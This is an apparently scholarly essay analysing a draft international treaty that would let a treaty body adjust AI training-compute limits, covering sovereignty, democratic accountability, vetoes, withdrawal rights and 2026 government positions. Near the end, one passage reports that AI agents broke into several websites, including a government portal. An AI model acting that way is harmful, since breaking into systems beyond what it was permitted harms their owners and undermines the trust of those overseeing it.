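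### China's treaty and foreign relations laws

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that acts for the legislature between annual sessions, decides whether to ratify important treaties. The President then ratifies them. Under the 1990 law on treaty procedure, important treaties include political ones and any that conflict with existing Chinese statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many others. The MIRI draft would go to the Standing Committee.

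That law also requires amendments to follow a procedure similar to the one used for the original treaty. It doesn't settle whether a threshold change made by a treaty body counts as an amendment. Practice under the Montreal Protocol suggests that such a change need not count as one. In 2007 the parties moved the deadline for developing countries to phase out HCFCs from 2040 to 2030, and the change bound China without new ratification. But China took part in that decision and had time and foreign money to carry it out.

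Under China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023, treaties must not conflict with the constitution. The law also requires China to carry out its treaties in good faith, but without harming its sovereignty, security or public interests. The government could use the condition about harm to resist an unwelcome threshold, although under the Vienna Convention it could not rely on domestic law to excuse a breach.

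In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and also interprets the constitution and supervises its enforcement, so no independent court would decide whether the threshold was constitutional. A public ruling against a treaty that the leadership supports is therefore very unlikely, and outsiders have few decisions from which to predict how China would treat a treaty body's later orders. The constitution does not state what rank treaties have in domestic law, so China would probably apply a new limit through a statute or State Council regulations.

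China usually protects itself by excluding certain provisions when it joins a treaty. It has joined several treaties, including those on genocide, discrimination against women and terrorist bombings, without accepting the clauses that send disputes to the International Court of Justice. When it ratified the convention against torture in 1988, it also refused to let the treaty's committee investigate reports of systematic torture. If China disputes how far such an exclusion reaches, it may reject the resulting ruling, as it did with the South China Sea award.

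China can accept intrusive inspection when it considers the terms equal. It admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it joined the World Trade Organization, whose rules gave it no way to opt out of trade panels. The MIRI draft would suit China's usual position better than a treaty with a compulsory court, because China could veto any finding against itself. The main exception is the draft's emergency power, under which an official whom China had helped to appoint could bind it for up to thirty days to a limit that neither the Standing Committee nor the State Council had approved. Chinese law has no published precedent for that.

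## Democratic control, vetoes and the right to leave

If France amends its constitution, joins the treaty and passes every statute it needs, the Director-General's order of 1 March is lawful in France, and the laboratory stops its run. French voters who think the order is a mistake can vote out their president and parliament, but neither chose the new limit or can restore the old one.

### The democratic objection

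In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), the political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that better institutions could solve this problem. The larger a political unit is, the less each citizen's vote counts. Voters seldom control foreign policy even in their own country, because few of them follow it closely. There is also no obviously fair way to weight the votes of large and small countries. One vote per state gives a citizen of Malta hundreds of times the influence of an American, while one vote per person lets a few populous countries outvote the rest. Dahl concluded that international organisations are bargaining systems run by governments and officials. A country may have good reasons to join one, but it should weigh the loss of democratic control against them.

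In *Law Without Nations?* (2005), Jeremy Rabkin argues that constitutional government needs a sovereign state, because only a state both makes law for a people and answers to that people for enforcing it. An international body has no police, taxpayers or voters of its own, so it can issue a rule and leave national governments to pay for enforcing it and take the blame. He accepts treaties in which states exchange definite promises, but objects to handing over the power to decide what the law will be.

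Hathaway notes that strong supporters of international law share the worry about accountability, and cites Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who distinguish accountability to those who give an official power from accountability to those the official's decisions affect. The Director-General would be fairly accountable in the first sense to the United States and China, which can dismiss whoever holds the post. France also gives the Director-General power by joining, but cannot take part in a dismissal. Nobody in the system is accountable to the laboratory's engineers, who are among the people affected.

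Hathaway replies that many domestic laws also lack majority support. Treaties pose a special problem when a country joins them through a different process from the one it uses for statutes, because a faction can then use a treaty to secure a policy it could not pass as a statute. In most countries the two processes are nearly the same. The United States is unusual in excluding the House of Representatives from treaty approval, and Hathaway would send more agreements to both houses for a majority vote. That would improve the decision to grant power to a treaty body, but Dahl and Rabkin are mainly concerned with what happens after the power is granted.

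### Can an international body make democracy work better?

The best-known answer is *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), by Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik. They argue that constitutional democracy requires voter control, but also checks on special interests, protection for minorities and well-informed public debate, which international bodies can sometimes provide better than a national parliament. Trade agreements make it harder for one industry to win a tariff at everyone else's expense, and human rights courts protect people whom a majority would ignore. The three scholars accept that such bodies may reduce participation, and would judge each one by its overall effect on democracy.

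A compute threshold fits the argument about special interests quite well. A handful of companies would gain a great deal from a higher limit, while the risk is spread over everyone. If each parliament set its own limit, those companies could press every government by warning that rivals abroad would get ahead. But Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi objected in 2011 that organised interests capture international bodies too. Under the MIRI draft, a company that persuaded either Washington or Beijing could block any lasting cut in the limit. Some companies might even lobby for a lower limit. The draft allows continued use of existing models, so a firm that already owned one of the strongest would benefit from a rule that stopped newcomers from training a model as strong.

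The argument about minorities needs adjusting because foreigners may have the least say. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, an American training run could kill people in France, who have no vote in American elections. Without a treaty, the French do not fully govern themselves either. This is a good argument for an international limit but a poor one for the draft's voting rule, which also leaves the French without a vote.

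The draft does badly on public debate. Voters could hardly judge a new threshold without knowing what the Technical Body's tests had found. The body "may" give governments a summary of the results, but it does not have to. It can release details to governments or the public if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

Setting a threshold is only partly a technical question, so defenders might partly answer Dahl's objection by arguing that it is too technical for voters. Experts can measure how much more a training run of a given size achieves than it did last year, but how much danger to accept in exchange for better medicines or a stronger economy is a political choice. A body that lowers the limit just enough to offset better training methods is carrying out a choice that parliaments have already made. If it cuts the limit further, it is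 making a new choice, and Dahl's objection is much stronger against the power to do that.

### What delay costs

Most ways of giving voters more control slow decisions down, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less restrictive during the delay. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the threshold would permit a model whose performance had originally required eight times the permitted compute.

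Newer estimates vary widely. In February 2026, Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, gave a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. This figure covers all stages of training, while the 2024 estimate covered only the first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the cheapest models to reach each level of ability and found a halving time of two months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found lower rates, near threefold both for training and for the fall in the price of a given test score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold.

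For each delay, the table shows how large a run a developer would have needed before the delay to match a run at the unchanged limit after it. Sizes are given as multiples of the limit.

| Delay | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | Tenfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the life of an emergency order in the MIRI draft) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 months (New START, a US–Russian arms treaty, from signature to entry into force) | 2.5 | 6.8 | 30 |
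| 2 years | 9 | 100 | 3,600 |
| 2.5 years (the UN convention against torture) | 16 | 350 | 33,000 |

New START needed only two ratifications, and even that delay would be a serious problem at the middle rate of progress. Treaties with many parties can take far longer. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights took more than nine years to enter into force, according to the dates Hathaway gives. Ratifying each new threshold separately would therefore take far too long unless progress slows dramatically.

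A parliament could avoid both delay and delegation by writing a schedule of future cuts into the treaty, but nobody knows what the schedule should be. Ho's range implies that the right cut after two years could be anywhere from fourfold to 2,500-fold. This uncertainty is probably the best argument for letting a treaty body adjust the number.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for letting one official act alone. At the tenfold rate, waiting a week for a vote allows less than 5 percent more progress. Steady progress never creates an emergency, so the Director-General's power to act alone is useful mainly for sudden jumps such as the transformer.

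The treaty might also change the rate of efficiency progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a breakdown of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, in which changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700 and everything else about 2.6. If that is right, a cap on the size of training runs would slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. But Epoch AI warns that the evidence comes from small experiments extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and thinks better data accounts for much of the gain. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute. That saving equals about eighteen months of progress at tenfold a year, so a ruling on whether synthetic data counts toward the cap could matter more than many changes to the cap itself.

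### Vetoes and unequal votes

A veto protects a state's exclusive authority at home, because no foreign majority can impose a lasting limit on that state without its consent. It also protects self-government if the state's voters can punish a government that uses the veto badly. It does not protect other states, and giving every state a veto would be unworkable. If each of a hundred parties had an independent 1 percent chance of blocking a change, only about 37 percent of changes would pass.

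Vetoing a change to a compute threshold also does not preserve the existing situation, because the limit loosens in practice every month that the number stays the same. A government that wants more powerful AI can therefore get it by withholding agreement to a lower threshold. Scher and colleagues say that the consensus rule makes the draft resistant to pressure to relax thresholds. The rule does make the number hard to raise, but the same number permits more powerful AI over time. The drafters could instead have the threshold fall by a modest amount each year unless the Executive Council agreed to stop it. Parliaments would have approved those cuts in advance, and a government could then use its veto to protect the limit.

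France would still have no vote. Under the draft, parties outside the Council can recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. All of these parties can attend a review conference every three years, and the Council can invite those it chooses to its debates. The commentary says that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", yet under the article an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that fewer members can react faster, and they leave its membership open to negotiation.

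Whether this respects the sovereign equality of states, a founding principle of the UN Charter, depends on what equality requires. A 1970 UN declaration lists its elements, including equality before the law, territorial integrity and the free choice of a political system. The list does not include an equal vote in every organisation, and states can agree to unequal votes, as they did when they accepted the Security Council. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the legal scholar Gerry Simpson separates equality in making law from equality in having it applied. States have often given up equality in making law. Equality in having it applied is closer to the core of the principle. Under the MIRI draft, states would give up both, because the United States and China could each block a finding that they had broken the rules.

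So the draft's voting rule is probably lawful if France freely accepts it, but it is hard to justify to French voters. Two reforms would make it easier to justify without giving every state a veto. The parties outside the Council could elect a few of its members, and a permanent change could fail if, say, a third of all parties objected.

### Limits on the power itself

**Objection periods.** An objection period that lets each state opt out, as many existing treaties do, protects exclusive authority at home almost completely, but it would make an AI treaty unreliable. A collective objection, such as the one-third rule, avoids this problem but protects a state only if others agree with it. Ten months to reject a health amendment was already short for some parliaments, but in that time a compute limit would loosen almost sevenfold at the middle rate. It would be better to apply the new threshold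 at once and cancel it if enough states objected later, though a company might then lose months of work to a limit that was later cancelled.

**A fixed range** is the safeguard that best protects self-government, because voters learn the strictest possible limit before their country joins. The body can still act just as quickly while the threshold stays inside the range. But the range could run out soon. A range from 10^24 down to 10^22 FLOP would last about four years at the threefold rate, two at the tenfold rate and a little over one at the sixtyfold rate. Parliaments would then have to vote again, perhaps just as the danger was growing. The treaty could instead let the body lower the limit by no more than the gain in training efficiency shown in published tests. That rule would last longer, though developers would dispute the tests.

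When an emergency order lapses after thirty days, the decision returns to the governments that normally make it. As long as the Director-General cannot simply reissue the order, this protects self-government where voters can influence one of those governments, and it protects exclusive authority at home everywhere. But expiry also makes the order less reliable, because a newly discovered training method can still be used on day thirty-one. A company could pause its run, wait for the order to lapse while the Council is deadlocked, and then resume. The parties could let a majority of the Council extend the order for a further fixed period, but on a Council of two, both members would have to agree.

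Review by a tribunal that can annul decisions beyond the body's powers protects legal independence more directly than the other safeguards do, because it stops the body from enlarging its own mandate. Review causes little delay if the order stays in force while the judges consider it. However, the judges may annul a sound decision because they misunderstand the technology. Review also does little for voters who think a lawful threshold is unwise.

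### Leaving under the Vienna Convention

A state that cannot change a decision may still want to leave the treaty. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows it to leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, the presumption under Article 56 is that no state may leave, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Hathaway notes that most treaties have exit clauses and that very few expressly forbid withdrawal.

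Article 62, on unforeseen changes of circumstances, offers another possible way out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the most likely case would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than its members. That would be a serious change, but a court would have trouble calling it unforeseen, because the MIRI draft contains export controls and Protective Actions aimed at this possibility. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, partly because the treaty had procedures for adapting to new environmental knowledge. A state trying to leave an adjustable AI treaty would face the same difficulty.

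The MIRI draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving, while Finke proposes four. Scher and colleagues want the longer period to make sure that the departing state cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has started building a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months. Finke notes that four months is shorter than the notice required in most of the 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined.

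Four months is a cautious figure for the largest data centres, since a gigawatt site usually takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). It is less cautious for a treaty with a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. About 400 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and an outsider that already owned the chips would not need a new data centre. Finke acknowledges that the reasoning changes if the smallest restricted facility is easier to build.

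Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because of the record of such clauses. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not recognise the withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, did not allow its members to leave until the end of 1936. Finke regards it as relatively successful, though Japan left at the first opportunity.

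Finke would also end the agreement after five years so that it does not last indefinitely by default. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, such as progress in safety research. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed term protects self-government in a way that an exit clause does not, because a government has to justify staying rather than organise a departure. But Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to end could spend the last years preparing to scale up, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal.

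### When leaving costs too much

Hathaway's defence rests mainly on the right to revoke a delegation. That right may be expensive to use, but a state must be able to use it when public opinion or circumstances change significantly. Britain's departure from the EU shows that a state can use such a right even when doing so is expensive. It gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after agreeing to a financial settlement that its government put at £35 to £39 billion.

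If France left the MIRI draft treaty, it could no longer count on buying AI chips or on other countries' restraint towards it. Those are benefits of membership, which no state has a right to keep after it leaves. But France would also have to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them. It would therefore leave without the hardware it had when it joined, whereas Britain could return to making its own trade policy after it left the EU.

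Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because one departure could start a race that others felt they had to join. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chip clusters. Their concern is reasonable, since an agreement that any major developer can leave at short notice gives the others little security. But making the treaty more reliable in this way also weakens the protection that the right to leave gives its members.

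The threat of attack after withdrawal is harder to defend. Under the draft, a state that has left remains subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. A treaty can make some obligations survive withdrawal, and a duty not to use certain hardware might be one of them. But consent given years earlier is a much weaker basis for bombing a country that has since withdrawn it, because the UN Charter's ban on the use of force prevails over other treaties. If the treaty allowed only strikes that the Charter permits, the departing state would be in the same legal position as a country that had never joined.

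With that correction, France would keep its legal independence, since it could decide on its own to end its obligations. If it left, it would regain exclusive authority over training runs but have very little capacity to carry them out. Its voters could elect a government that promised to leave, but few governments would want to give up most of the country's AI industry to escape one unwelcome threshold.

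Withdrawal also takes too long to protect a country from a single order. If France gave notice on 1 March, the day the Director-General lowered the limit, it would remain bound until July under Finke's proposal and until the following March under the MIRI draft. The emergency order would have expired long before either date. A threat to leave by the United States or China would have some effect immediately, because the agreement could hardly survive without either of them. France has no such leverage, so the treaty itself would need to protect it, by keeping the threshold within a narrow range and giving France a share of the votes.

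## What governments say about binding AI rules

The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its Executive Council. In 2026 American leaders repeatedly rejected international control of AI, while China called for rules centred on the United Nations. So far neither government has offered to let an international body change a binding limit on training runs.

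### The American objections

On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington and called for "innovation sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should build and control all its own technology, and said the real measure of sovereignty is "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs".

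Helberg was describing practical freedom of action, not legal independence. By this measure, a treaty that stopped American companies from training larger models would make the United States less sovereign, even if the Senate had approved it and the President could withdraw from it at any time. It also implies that a country with no advanced technology industry has very little sovereignty to lose, which few of its citizens would accept.

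At the same summit, Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, called it a "myth" that global governance of AI was developing in the UN or in the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. He said more than 20 countries supported the American declaration.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also refused to "stifle growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the Justice Department would watch AI closely. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said AI had "some bad elements" that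 needed careful management.

These statements combine three objections:

- International bodies should not control AI, whatever they decide.
- Nobody should slow AI down.
- Limits could cost the United States its lead over China.

Different treaties would answer different objections. If the United States and China each enforced a fixed cap at home, with no treaty body, the first objection would largely disappear but the second would remain. A UN laboratory that tested models and published the results would answer the second objection, because it wouldn't slow anyone down, but not the first, because it would still be an international body. A cap that bound China equally and was verified by inspections would answer much of the third.

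The first objection seems to be more than a pretext for the second, because the United States has also opposed bodies that have no power to slow AI development. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed forty experts to a scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but cannot restrict anyone. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. In 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

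The American veto in the MIRI draft would address only some of the US government's stated objections. The Director-General could still impose a stricter limit for thirty days, and the limit already in the draft would slow American companies from the start.

### What China supports

China released the "Xiong'an Vision" in October 2026. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the document favours AI regulation centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation for developing countries. At the talks in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026).

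China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials said its purposes were to cooperate on innovation, help developing countries, and coordinate rules and technical standards. A year later, its legal form was still under debate. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang compares four possible models for it. No treaty in force gives the organisation power over a compute threshold.

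Rules centred on the UN would leave China with a good deal of control. The General Assembly can generally only make recommendations to states. The Security Council can bind them, but China has a veto there. A new treaty negotiated at the UN would bind China only if it joined.

When Chinese officials connect AI with sovereignty, they are often talking about foreign suppliers. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asks anyone who provides AI products abroad to respect the other country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. These are claims to exclusive authority at home, directed at companies and governments rather than treaty bodies.

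China's 2023 initiative supports testing and risk assessment but does not provide for foreign inspectors to carry them out. Under the MIRI draft, American inspectors would have to approve every Chinese training run above 10^22 FLOP after seeing its code and data. China already admits international inspectors to chemical plants, so it does not object to all outside verification. But those inspectors work for an international organisation and check whether a plant is making weapons, and they do not decide whether a Chinese company may start an ordinary commercial project.

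### The UN vote of November 2026

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and that the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

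The draft presents the UN as a forum where governments can discuss how civilian AI might help development. It also covers support for the scientific panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all UN members. The Assembly had already created both in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The vote was not about a binding regulator, and even a unanimous vote would not have obliged any state to limit a training run.

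Most of the reported objections concerned procedure or particular passages. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the text lacked consensus, and the United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

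Support was also qualified. Mexico voted in favour but wanted countries to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions, especially on technology sharing and development aid, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The accusation may be partly true, since rich countries often resist promises to share technology, but it doesn't fit the EU's record on the two UN bodies. In July the EU had called the first Global Dialogue "a unique moment" in a statement from its diplomatic service, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence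 Governance* (EEAS, 2026).

European leaders also asked for more oversight of AI in the months before the vote. In September, Irish prime minister Micheál Martin endorsed a joint declaration at the UN that called for greater oversight of advanced models (NewsIreland.EU, *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands*, 2026). In October, European Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that the EU wanted to work with others on verification and model evaluation. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports broad support in the Parliament for cooperation with both the United States and China.

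The sponsor probably mattered as well. In 2025 only Argentina and the United States voted against the same committee's text on digital technology, according to the United Nations (2025). It seems unlikely that more than fifty governments turned against international cooperation on technology within a year.

### What the proposals would delegate

At the UN in September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. He also wanted the leading AI countries to share information about new dangers. In Bradley and Kelley's terms, a duty to share information would be a commitment, not a delegation.

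Huang's design for the World AI Cooperation Organization goes much further, although it is a scholar's proposal and not Chinese policy. States would first join a framework convention, then take on more obligations through protocols as they reached agreement. The organisation could set binding standards for high-risk civilian AI, including rules for safety tests. It would monitor compliance and help settle disputes. States would be equal in its main assembly, and committees of safety specialists would do the technical work. A separate facility, with its own protocol and voting rules, would evaluate advanced models.

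If each protocol needed separate ratification, as protocols usually do, a parliament would know roughly which powers it was granting each time. The specialists' work would carry "enforcement weight", but Huang does not explain whether a state could reject a new standard after joining the protocol. Excluding military AI would also leave a large gap, since a model trained above 10^24 FLOP for an army could be as dangerous as one trained for a company.

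| Proposal | What states would delegate | To whom | Could a decision bind a state that disagreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian draft resolution | No binding authority | Nobody | No |
| UN scientific panel (already appointed) | Research and advice | Forty experts | No |
| Guterres's risk framework | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Huang's design | Standards, monitoring and dispute settlement for civilian AI | An assembly of equal states, with expert committees | Probably, depending on the protocol |
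| MIRI draft | Thresholds, inspections and findings of violation | The United States and China, with the Technical Body | Yes |

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgent, given technology leaders' own warnings. Xinhua noted that several American industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. But it would be hard to delegate power to a treaty body quickly, since France might first have to amend its constitution and the US Senate would probably have to approve the treaty.

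Chatham House, a British think tank, suggested in March 2026 that binding rules may come only after a crisis. The Security Council's 2001 order on terrorist financing fits that pattern. The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample, because governments agreed to phase out CFCs based on scientific measurements, before most of the expected harm had occurred.

The crisis would apparently have to be worse than anything in 2026. By November, OpenAI's agents had broken into several websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories had reported similar incidents. In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump still promised to block international regulation, according to a Hürriyet Daily News report that also mentioned the break-ins. Waiting for a crisis also weakens self-government, because governments that create a body in a hurry are more likely to give it vague powers, and parliaments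 have less time to set a range for the threshold or ask for a vote.

### Legal bar, bargaining position or preference?

When a government invokes sovereignty against a treaty body, it may mean that its law forbids the delegation, that it wants better terms, or that it dislikes the policy. If the law forbids the delegation, the same bar should apply to similar powers over other subjects. If the government wants better terms, its objection should soften when it is offered a veto or a seat on the body. If it dislikes the policy, the state's position should change when a new government takes office or when the limit becomes less burdensome.

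**The United States.** American law would complicate an adjustable AI threshold but probably would not forbid one, particularly if a federal agency adopted each new figure. In their speeches, Trump, Helberg and Landau emphasised growth, private enterprise and American leadership rather than the Constitution. During Trump's first term, the United States proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to the chemical weapons list, a change that bound every party with no opt-out but cost American companies almost nothing.

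American policy on AI has also changed with the presidency. Under President Biden, the United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which more than 120 other states backed and the Assembly adopted without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). A few months later, the United States supported a Chinese resolution on access to AI. Both resolutions were non-binding, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* notes, so supporting them does not prove that Biden would have accepted a body with power over American companies.

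The US refusal to discuss AI governance at the UN is therefore mostly a policy preference, which a later president could reverse. The demand for a veto would be harder to change. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which suggests that both parties resist binding foreign rulings.

China seems to treat sovereignty more as a bargaining position. It has accepted chemical inspections, binding appeal rulings in trade disputes and faster cuts to its use of HCFCs, but it has refused clauses in several treaties that would let the International Court of Justice hear disputes. It seems to accept outside authority when the terms are equal and the benefits are clear. An AI treaty that gave China a veto and required matching inspections in China and the United States would fit that record, but China might still refuse to show American inspectors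 its most valuable code.

**The European Union.** The legal bars are most serious in Europe, where judges can stop a treaty before ratification, but European politicians are also among the most willing to negotiate one. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that called, among other things, for an international agreement on technologies affecting global security (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Member states already let the Commission change the FLOP threshold in the AI Act, but they and their voters have a say in the institutions that supervise the Commission. They would have no say in the two-member Council proposed in the MIRI draft.

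**Developing countries.** Many governments outside the small group of AI powers care most about who makes the rules. Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Chumakov appealed to the same grievance by praising countries that did not want a handful of states and corporations to dictate their digital future.

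Under the MIRI draft, two states would set the AI limit. Many developing countries already accept binding decisions under the ozone treaty, where any adjustment put to a vote needs the support of a majority of developing countries. Similar voting rights would make an AI body much easier for them to join, but would also make it look more like the "globalist scheme" that Trump rejected.
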